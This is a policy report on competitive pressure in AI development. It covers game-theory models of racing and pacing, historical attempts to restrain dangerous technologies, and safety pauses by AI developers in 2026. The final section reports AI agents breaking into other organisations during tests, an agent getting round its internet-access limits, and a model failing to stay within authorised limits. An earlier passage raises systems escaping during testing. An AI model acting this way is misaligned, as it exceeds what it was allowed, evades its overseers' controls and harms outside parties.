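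Two months later, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, studied firms that can slow down, pause and resume. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, both firms face a hazard rate, which may rise with the distance between the two, until the threshold catches up.

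The firms can therefore pace themselves by advancing exactly as fast as the threshold, which means giving up some growth but taking on no risk. Whether they do so depends on whether both would be better off pacing together than racing together, and on whether a firm would want to slow down even if its rival never did.

In their worked example, the threshold advances at speed 0.5. A unit of a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and a unit of its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If both firms race instead of pacing, each makes an extra 0.5 units of progress per unit of time, so each firm's profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. A firm that slows down alone loses 0.5 × 2 = 1 in profit growth, because its rival keeps racing. The values 0.5 and 1 divide the possible hazard rates into three regions.

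| Hazard rate of racing | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing, because growth is worth more to both firms than safety |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Only pacing, because slowing down pays even beside a rival that races |

If the hazard rate rises as the firms pull away from safety, the relevant figure is the constant rate that would make racing equally unattractive. The table covers firms that start level with each other and with the threshold, and whose strategies depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold.

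The example has a hazard rate of 0.9, in the middle region. Pacing together is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing together about 0.34, so both would prefer to pace. If one firm has a lead of 0.1 and races, it gets 0.345 times its current profit. If it instead slows down until its rival catches up, it gets about 0.370 if the rival then paces, but only 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. So the leader's decision depends on which response it expects.

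The firms can settle that expectation with a threat. Each firm paces for as long as the other has always paced, and races forever once the other stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh showed that in the lower two regions, provided the hazard rate never rises above the upper cutoff, this works exactly when both firms do at least as well pacing together as racing together. The firms need no contract or regulator, but they do need a shared understanding of what counts as a failure to pace.

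Faster progress in safety helps, because rivals then give up less growth by pacing. If the threshold advanced at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the two cutoffs would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. A constant hazard rate of 0.9 would then be high enough to leave pacing as the only outcome.

But pacing also requires that the firms not start too far ahead of safety. If the hazard rate in the example is 0.9 everywhere above the threshold, two firms that are level with each other wait for safety to catch up only if they are less than about 0.06 units above the threshold. Racing firms get that far ahead in about an eighth of a unit of time. The example's firms discount future profits steeply, so they are especially unwilling to wait, but any firms will race if safety is far enough behind. The model also assumes that everyone knows where the threshold is. Nobody can locate such a threshold for AI, and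 two developers who disagreed about it could each believe that the other had stopped pacing.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

The threat to race in response deters a firm from speeding up only if its rivals would notice. Developers often have internal models more capable than the ones they release. Fudenberg and Koh represented this by hiding all progress for a fixed lag before release. A firm can then race in secret for the length of the lag and build a lead before its rival responds.

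With a constant hazard rate of 0.9 and the other numbers from the example, the firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is no longer than about 0.6 units of time. A firm that races in secret for that long gains a lead of about 0.3. With a longer lag, the lead would be large enough to make cheating worthwhile despite the race that follows. Below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing. At or above the upper cutoff, the firms can pace however long the lag is, because slowing down is in each firm's interest anyway.

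Fudenberg and Koh concluded that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by having an outside evaluator work within the company. This goes further than publishing test results when a model is released. Their analysis may understate the problem, since they assume that unreleased AI models pose no danger. A system that could escape or do damage during testing would put both firms at risk before the rival knew it existed.

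### How much the prize adds to the race

Neither of these models estimates how much competition speeds up real AI development. The economist Gan (2026) tried to estimate this for three frontier developers in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. He followed them through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. It uses 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

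Gan counts both state and step hazards. A year of safety research cuts the hazard rate at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. Delay therefore makes later models safer, but it also prolongs the state hazard from the models already in use.

One of the three developers wins a commercial prize worth half of everything they stand to gain together. Arriving early improves a developer's odds, but one that is a year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning.

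Gan then asked how much another month of delay must lower the cumulative hazard for a developer to accept it. For a racing developer, the required reduction is about 8.3 percent a month, and it has three parts.

- Discounting accounts for 0.25. Later profits are worth less than earlier ones, so even a single owner of all three developers would demand this much.
- Uncounted harm to others accounts for 0.5. When one developer waits, it protects the future profits of all three, but it counts only its own. It therefore demands three times as much protection in return for the same delay.
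- The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5. A month's delay costs a developer about 1.7 percentage points of its chance of winning, or about 2.5 percent of all it stands to gain. This also triples, because the developer counts only a third of the protection.

Under a common rule, only the 0.25 remains, because one of the three will win the prize at any speed and the rule includes the protection that each gives the others. The next table compares the results.

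| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without a contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The share under the common rule looks close to a complete halt, but the developers' computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share eventually allows a great deal of research. The rule would also maximise only the three developers' combined profits. Like Fudenberg and Koh, Gan left out everyone else's losses.

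### What the numbers rest on

Gan's inputs are judgements about a scenario, not measurements. He took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability, then chose a strength of contest that would make them do so. The 7.5 is therefore the rivalry needed to explain an assumed speed, not evidence that rivalry is that strong.

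The result depends on the assumed danger. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the hurdle is only 1.7 percent a month, and a common rule lowers the risk from 25 to about 4 percent. If the chance is below about 12 percent, discounting and uncounted harm are enough in the model to push developers past the assumed speed, even without a contest. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5 to 10 percent is below that level, although an estimate for a full-speed takeoff would probably be higher.

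The contest's share of the blame also depends on which of the two forces is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each developer instead first starts to count all the harm its own research adds, the chance falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The contest's share averages 65 percent across the two orders. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent, the contest's share is 69 percent when it is removed first, 20 percent when it is removed second, and 44 percent on average.

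The two forces multiply each other, so neither order is the correct one. A developer that ignores two thirds of the benefit of waiting in effect gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize. The calculation supports the claim that both forces matter in this scenario, but not a precise division between them.

### One developer's restraint and a common rule

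In Gan's model, if one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule and its two rivals remain free to choose, the rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the developers would achieve if all three followed the rule.

Most of this improvement comes from removing the danger of the restrained developer's own research. If the rivals had carried on as before, the chance would still have fallen to about 61 percent. Milder restraint has similar results. If one developer cuts its research share to 10 percent, the chance falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

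When one developer slows down, its rivals may not. Their response to a small slowdown depends on how large the prize is compared with what each developer keeps even if it loses. Rivals slow down a little when the prize is relatively large and speed up when it is relatively small. Gan's main scenario lies exactly on the boundary between these cases, so a small slowdown has almost no effect on rivals, and only a large one slows them.

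A shared but unenforced pledge to slow down fails for a different reason. Once all three developers have slowed to the common pace, another month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by only 0.25 percent. Each developer would accept that delay only if it lowered the hazard by about 8.3 percent, so each would gain by breaking the pledge.

### Why audits leave the race on

Governments and companies might prefer to check safety work without limiting speed, as in the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Gan examined what would happen if such checks persuaded every developer to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent. The racing developers respond by raising the share used for capability from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent.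 It would be about 4 percent if developers used the same share for safety and also followed a common rule on speed.

Developers speed up because, with better safety, each month of waiting removes less danger, while the prize for arriving first is as large as before. They also speed up if safety research becomes more productive. A 25 percent improvement would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept their speed, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. Audits can therefore reduce the danger considerably in this model, but they do not remove the reason to race. The model does not show how well real audits work, since Gan represented them only as more or better safety research.

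Gan found that one other policy, requiring every developer to publish its capability findings immediately, would slow developers to the pace of the common rule. Nobody could get ahead, and each developer would bear the full danger that its research added to their shared technology. In practice, developers publish late and leave out some findings. Immediate publication would also help foreign rivals, which the model omits.

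### What the models agree on and what their assumptions decide

In all three models, rivals hold back only if the danger is large compared with what an advance is worth to them. Below some level of risk, they race even though everyone knows the risk and a disaster would ruin them all. The firms care only about their own losses. Fudenberg and Koh pointed out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society.

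In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can hold back without outside enforcement because each firm can adjust its speed in response to the other's. In Gan's model, developers choose one research share for the whole period and cannot punish a rival that breaks a pledge, so no voluntary pledge can hold. Mutual restraint therefore remains possible despite Gan's result, though Fudenberg and Koh's model does not show that three or more real companies could achieve it. Restraint depends largely on whether developers can detect a rival's progress and respond before it gives the rival a lasting advantage.

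The two models also give different results for faster safety progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, it encourages pacing, because firms that stay behind the threshold face no danger and can now move faster. In Gan's model, it encourages racing, because no pace is completely safe and better safety reduces the benefit of delay. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption suits a danger that precautions can eliminate, such as a known fault with a reliable repair. Most people describe the risk from advanced AI as more like the danger in Gan's model, which research reduces gradually.

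The effect of transparency also depends on whether rivals can respond to each other. In the one-shot race model, learning that a rival is close can make both teams less careful, because neither can respond afterwards. When firms can respond, transparency usually helps, although Fudenberg and Koh found an exception in which faster news tempts distrustful firms to wait for each other. News that a rival has stopped lets a firm stop too, and news of a rival's internal progress makes cheating harder, but only sharing the findings themselves removes the advantage of being first.

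Even with a formal agreement, rivals would still need to watch each other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries that can monitor each other at a cost. Cooperation is possible when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can reach the frontier where development was frozen more and more quickly, leaving the other less time to respond. In one of Gan's examples, the countries can sustain the pause for just under 19 months.

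## Have safety fears slowed dangerous technologies before?

Since the 1930s, scientists and governments have tried several times to hold back a technology because they feared it. Some of these attempts stopped the work for months or decades. In other cases, people kept developing the technology despite their fears.

### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous energy. A neutron, a particle found in the nucleus of an atom, would make one atom release two more neutrons, which would do the same to other atoms. By 1935 he was urging colleagues to share dangerous results only with laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that leading British physicists thought his idea was unworkable and secrecy was alien to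 science.

At the end of 1938, researchers discovered that neutrons could split uranium atoms, a process called fission. The next question was whether fission released enough new neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Only two groups were running experiments that could answer it, one under Frédéric Joliot in Paris and one at Columbia University in New York, where Szilard worked with Enrico Fermi. But both groups believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the same question.

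Szilard wrote to Joliot in February 1939 to suggest that they might need to withhold their results. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and did not mention secrecy. The French heard nothing more for weeks, so in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia group had found the same thing but asked its journal to delay the papers. At the end of March, Szilard's circle proposed a wider scheme. Physicists would send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery, the journals would withhold the papers from publication, and laboratories in four democracies would exchange copies privately. British physicists, a competing group in Washington and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed to cooperate, but Joliot refused.

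Joliot's team doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual pact. If others published first, the French might lose the credit, and with it funding for nuclear power research. They also expected private copies to reach Germany, and they thought a bomb was many years away. An inaccurate news release had also led them to believe that Americans had already published the main result. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, instead attributes the refusal to a letter that one American journal had printed before everyone joined the scheme. In both accounts, Joliot refused partly because Americans seemed to have published already.

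The attempt delayed the Columbia papers by only a few weeks. In April, the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

An attempt at secrecy succeeded a year later. In June 1940, as German troops overran France, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send fission papers to a committee of physicists, which held back the sensitive ones. The government took no part. Breit told the editors that he expected the papers to be published eventually with their original dates, so authors would lose less by waiting. Szilard had also proposed paying young physicists for the publications they gave up. Grace, who cites the episode as a model for slowing AI, was unsure whether anyone had tried such payments. Weart writes that the government committee Szilard approached did almost nothing.

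Before Breit's committee existed, Fermi had reluctantly agreed to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable and relied on a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the measurement might have changed the course of the war. The secrecy may therefore have slowed Germany, but it did not slow the Americans, who used the same findings to build a bomb.

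### A race with only one competitor

In June 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs by 1943. His fear helped push the American project from research into production. That same month, Germany decided not to attempt a crash programme, according to *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). German officials and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers elsewhere.

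By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany's atomic bomb project was making no significant progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but he refused to treat the question as settled. That November, investigators who had followed the Allied armies into Europe reported that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon, but the Manhattan Project continued at full speed.

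The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project on Christmas Eve 1944, apparently the only scientist to resign because the German threat had gone. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that officials forbade him to discuss his reasons, and he lists the reasons colleagues gave him for staying. Most often, they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

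The Manhattan Project tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Neither Germany's defeat nor the worry that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere is known to have delayed the work. Rotblat's list suggests that a race can outlast its original purpose because the participants have other reasons to finish, as the scientists and their government did by then.

Americans made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites a 1961 intelligence estimate that the Soviets had four such missiles and the United States about forty. *Are you really in a race?* concludes from both episodes that people should check whether they have a rival before racing. One reader replied that this relies on hindsight, since being wrong in 1942 could have given the Nazis a monopoly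 on the bomb. The Bulletin article accepts that the scientists were right to start, given what they knew.

Some of these races were real. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, a committee of scientific advisers that included Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer recommended against building the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. President Truman overruled them within months. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one in 1955.

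These cases show that it can be hard to confirm that a rival is holding back. This is a problem for Fudenberg and Koh's models, in which firms can hold back once they see a rival do so. Groves received correct reports that Germany had no bomb project, but he would not act on them because not finding one did not prove that none existed.

### A ban that one side broke in secret

By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union both had advanced biological weapons (Tucker and Mahan, 2009, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, and the army destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Joy later cited this as proof that restraint was possible.

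Fear of an accident was probably not the main reason Nixon gave up germ weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that American planners worried that poorer countries would acquire these weapons as a cheap answer to the American nuclear arsenal. By giving them up, Nixon could signal that they were not worth having. The United States lost little, since it still had nuclear weapons.

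Britain then proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons. Its draft included inspections and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). American officials had thought the Soviets were unlikely to accept inspections. Cross (2021) reports that the American negotiator considered the result a "gentleman's agreement". Countries signed the treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975.

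A few months before the signing, Soviet leaders had approved a huge expansion of their own programme. It eventually included 40 to 50 facilities, some of which together could have produced thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to start. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992, but Leitenberg says nobody outside knows when, or whether, it ended completely.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) bases its explanation of the program largely on interviews with former weapons scientists, because the official records remain secret. Generals wanted to match any new Western technology and hoped for an advantage in a war with the United States or China. They also had good reason to expect that they could hide the work behind a large civilian biotechnology industry. Soviet biologists wanted money for genetic engineering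 and won it by "playing the military card", telling leaders that the Americans were already developing such weapons.

The Americans had encouraged this belief by using a double agent to tell the Soviets that the American programme continued in secret. The FBI and the US Army kept up this deception until mid-1971. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, says that it may have reinforced Soviet suspicions, but Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the deception did not affect the decision to break the treaty. The evidence therefore does not establish that the Soviets expanded their programme because they believed they were in a race, although the biologists clearly found the idea useful.

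Danger to the developers did not stop the work either. In 1937, a Soviet researcher caught plague in his laboratory and travelled to Moscow, where he infected two other people. All three died. The authorities responded by moving the institute to an island far from the city. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the programme continued.

### Pauses in biology

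Civilian biologists have had more success stopping work that frightened them. In the early 1970s, they learned to join DNA from different species, making recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which could cause tumours in rodents, into bacteria of a kind that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues warned that the bacteria might spread cancer.

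In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to suspend certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxin genes. Dozens of laboratories could have done this work, and some were competing intensely, but nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. It lasted until February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most experiments under precautions that matched the risk, including using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

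The general pause lasted about seven months, though some experiments waited nearly two years or longer. The technology still became useful, and in 1978 researchers used modified bacteria to make human insulin. The NIH relaxed its rules as work continued without the feared accidents. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called it a mistake.

In 2011, two groups of influenza researchers altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Work that makes a microbe more infectious or more deadly is one kind of "gain-of-function" research. Such work may help people prepare for natural pandemics, but an escaped virus could cause a pandemic. In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which they extended to about a year.

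After safety failures at federal laboratories, the US government imposed its own pause in October 2014 on new funding for work expected to make influenza or the viruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous in mammals. It affected about twenty projects, and the NIH later exempted roughly half of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when officials introduced a system for reviewing proposals. In May 2025, an executive order again told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function work while officials wrote a new policy.

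During the funding pause, the government could stop many projects without inspecting laboratories, because it could withhold their money. It could not stop foreign or privately funded researchers this way.

Restraint over editing human embryos has lasted longer. A change to an early embryo can pass to all later generations, so an error could harm people who never agreed to the risk. At an international summit in 2015, scientists said it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until they had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

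Safety fears did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui from editing human embryos and using them to start a pregnancy. In November 2018, he announced the birth of twin girls, whom he had hoped to make resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A 2020 survey of national policies by Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos.

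No scientist other than He Jiankui had announced a birth from an edited embryo by the end of 2025. But that year at least two American companies said they would develop the technology, and three scientific and industry groups asked for a ten-year moratorium. He's case is therefore evidence that other scientists can keep holding back after one person goes ahead, although their restraint may not last.

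The newest case is mirror-image bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many of life's molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, and living things use mainly one form of each. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules, and several laboratories hoped to build a whole bacterium from them. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and might spread widely because few natural predators could attack them.

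The signatories included researchers who had been working towards mirror-image cells themselves. They asked scientists not to build mirror-image bacteria, and funders not to pay for them, unless strong evidence showed that they would be safe. They thought the bacteria were at least ten years away. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, much of the discussion was about which earlier steps researchers should also give up, such as making a mirror-image version of the machinery that builds proteins. The call had not led to a binding international ban by the end of that year. It has also not been seriously tested, since nobody is yet close to making a mirror-image bacterium.

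### Nuclear power and the cost of caution

Nuclear power grew quickly in the 1960s and early 1970s and then slowed sharply in the United States. Regulators added safety requirements, sometimes during construction, and builders had to redo finished work. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in March 1979, the rules became stricter and public opposition grew. Utilities cancelled many planned reactors, and American regulators did not authorise construction of a new power reactor until 2012. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023.

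Many people think this caution did more harm than good. They argue that people feared rare, memorable accidents but accepted air pollution from coal plants, which killed far more people even when nothing went wrong. Coal plants also warm the climate. The climate scientists Kharecha and Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. The economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's nuclear closures were causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants ran more.

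Safety rules were only partly to blame for the slowdown in nuclear construction. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, high interest rates made slow construction expensive, and builders managed many projects badly. France built more than fifty reactors over the same decades, partly because it had little coal, oil or gas of its own. Stricter rules may also have prevented accidents. But if excessive fear caused even part of the slowdown, some people died who would have lived if more reactors had been built.

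As a medical example of the same problem, Grace says that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many of these deaths a vaccine would have prevented.

### Which features go with restraint?

The following table compares the cases. The delays are approximate, and the other entries are judgements about how things looked to the people involved.

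| Case and delay | Prize | Competitors | Ease of checking | Danger to developer | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939: weeks | Credit and research money | Two leading groups | Easy once a paper appeared | Remote | Private exchange of papers |
| Atomic bomb, 1942–45: none | Possibly decisive in war | One, plus an imagined rival | Very hard | Enemy's bomb feared more than own | None as powerful |
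| US biological weapons, from 1969: lasting | Small beside nuclear weapons | Two superpowers | Very hard | Accidents and foreign copies | Nuclear weapons |
| Soviet biological weapons, from 1971: none | A secret military advantage | One, after the US stopped | Very hard | Deadly local accidents | Nuclear weapons |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76: seven months to two years | Credit, later medicines | Dozens of laboratories | Fairly easy | Infection of staff | Other experiments |
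| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17: three years | Credit, knowledge of pandemics | A few laboratories | Easy for the funder | Infection of staff, then a pandemic | Safer studies |
| Edited embryos, since 2015: continuing | Small and slow to arrive | Many clinics | Hard before a birth | Mainly punishment | Embryo screening |
| Mirror-image bacteria, since 2024: continuing | Modest and distant | A few laboratories | Fairly easy so far | As great as for everyone | Mirror-image molecules made by chemists |
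| US nuclear power, from the 1970s: decades | Electricity, with little gain from being first | Many companies | Easy | Accidents and financial loss | Coal and gas |

Restraint was most common where being first brought little lasting advantage. A biologist who observed the seven-month moratorium that began in 1974 might lose some credit, but the moratorium held back competitors too. The American government, by contrast, thought that coming second to Germany in building an atomic bomb might mean losing the war. Coming second also seemed dangerous in the case of the hydrogen bomb.

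Substitutes also made it easier to hold back. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually screen their embryos instead of editing them, and American utilities could burn coal instead of building nuclear plants. Nixon could give up germ weapons because he had nuclear ones. But the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and kept developing germ weapons, so a substitute is not enough if leaders think having both weapons adds something.

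Ease of checking mattered most when somebody wanted to cheat. The Soviet Union could sign the convention and expand its programme because nobody had a right to inspect its laboratories. The biologists of 1974 needed no inspectors because most wanted to publish and depended on public funders. Checking may be especially hard with AI. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, software is harder to verify than most weapons, and a country can fake progress in AI and frighten others into pursuing abilities that nobody has.

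The number of competitors explains less than one might expect from the race models. Two leading groups failed to agree in 1939, while dozens of laboratories kept to the moratorium of 1974. The biologists had a respected group of leaders and a clear date for a decision. The French had only a telegram from refugees they considered marginal to the Columbia laboratory, and Weart reports that they might have found a request from Fermi or Bohr more credible.

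Danger to the people developing a technology has slowed work in some cases but not others. Fear of infecting themselves and others helped persuade biologists to pause. Soviet officials, who did not work in the laboratory themselves, responded to a deadly infection by moving the laboratory. Personal danger therefore seems to slow work mainly when the people at risk also make the decisions. It must also seem greater than the danger of losing, which it did not in 1942.

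These features tend to occur together, so nine cases are too few to separate their effects. Military technologies usually offer a larger prize and are harder to check than civilian ones. All the clear failures after 1939 were military, so secrecy, the size of the prize or the habits of armed forces could each explain much of the pattern.

### What a list of restrained technologies can prove

Grace's much longer list also includes fracking, genetically modified food, recreational drugs, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and research that involves human volunteers. She claims that caution or ethics has made progress on all of these much slower than it could have been, so slowing AI would not be radical. She adds that economic forces are often weaker than people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to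 turn it into a drug until 1939, even though about 300,000 Americans were dying of bacterial illnesses each year.

Some readers disputed Grace's conclusion. One thought the measures she grouped together as ways of slowing AI were very different in nature, and doubted that all of them were really about slowing it. Another argued that technological progress has driven most of humanity's success, so people should start with a strong presumption against stopping any technology. He also complained that many popular arguments against AI would apply just as well to harmless inventions. None of these objections refutes Grace's historical point that people do slow valuable technologies, sometimes for poor reasons.

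A more serious problem is how cases get onto such a list. A company that drops a dangerous idea after one meeting about its risks leaves less evidence for historians than a bomb or an epidemic does, so the known cases may understate how often caution works. But people also abandon ideas because they are expensive or useless, and may later say they did so out of caution. Grace wondered whether chemical and biological weapons belonged on her list or were just not very useful.

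Some apparent restraint is also false. In 1985, a historian listing cases of successful restraint could have included biological weapons, because both superpowers had signed the convention banning them and the Soviet programme was still secret. A count of known secret programmes will miss any that remain unexposed.

The list also contains few technologies that seemed to offer a decisive advantage over rivals. Grace's best counterexample is human genetic modification, which she thinks could make a country more competitive. Countries have avoided it largely without a formal agreement. But the benefits are uncertain, and a country would wait twenty years or more for the first edited children to grow up. Rivals could see the results and still have time to copy them. Leaders who expect a machine to transform their economy or army within a few years face a much stronger temptation.

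The record therefore shows that people can slow a valuable technology. It gives much less reason to expect restraint when competitors believe that the winner will gain lasting power over the others. Governments facing that prospect built the atomic and hydrogen bombs, and none of the successful pauses involved a comparable incentive.

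## Have safety concerns slowed AI developers so far?

Despite competing with each other, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or postponed some of their work in 2026, citing safety, while other developers carried on.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in a new version on 24 February. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

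According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate...*, the new policy still requires some delay. On this reading, if Anthropic is two months ahead and cannot show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, it must hold back until it can show this or until the two months have passed. Anthropic would use its lead for safety but would not fall behind, much like the leader in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

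The pauses began in the summer, after OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

On 18 August, OpenAI gave details of a two-week pause in training. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, connected the pause to the Hugging Face attack. It covered only reinforcement learning meant to prepare the latest models for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model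 it had placed at the highest level of cyber risk in its own safety rules. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. By 25 September, the company had stopped other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press connected this pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, instead said the trigger was an agent that got round limits on its internet access on 20 September. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, describes the pause as over and says that it came "at a real competitive cost", but does not say how long it lasted.

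On 28 September, news also came out that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It took larger steps on 30 November, when Dario Amodei announced that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The delay will last at least six weeks, and IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic will extend it if safety and security have not improved enough by January. Smaller research projects are continuing. The company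 also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another.

After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model to improve the abilities of later ones. Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step.

### Who kept going

Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* reports that the first, Argon, went to a small group of security specialists on 30 September. Google said a phased release was safer and that it would use the group's experience to improve the safeguards. Thirteen days later, on 13 October, Google made Argon available worldwide to paying developers and some subscribers, according to Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

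The next month, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the release of Carbon on 10 November, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Neon on 18 November. *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (Google, 2026) confirms both releases and also lists Hydrogen, a faster and cheaper model. It describes Carbon as Google's most powerful model and says developers can now direct a whole team of agents with one instruction.

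Koray Kavukcuoglu had recently taken over Google DeepMind from Demis Hassabis, who had said in January that he would favour a pause if every competitor joined. BolNews' *Google Accelerates Gemini 4 Launch; Closes AI Gap* reports that Kavukcuoglu said before the launch he wanted to release Gemini 4 "as soon as possible" and continue with "fast-paced iterations". Google was behind at the time, so it had an obvious reason to hurry.

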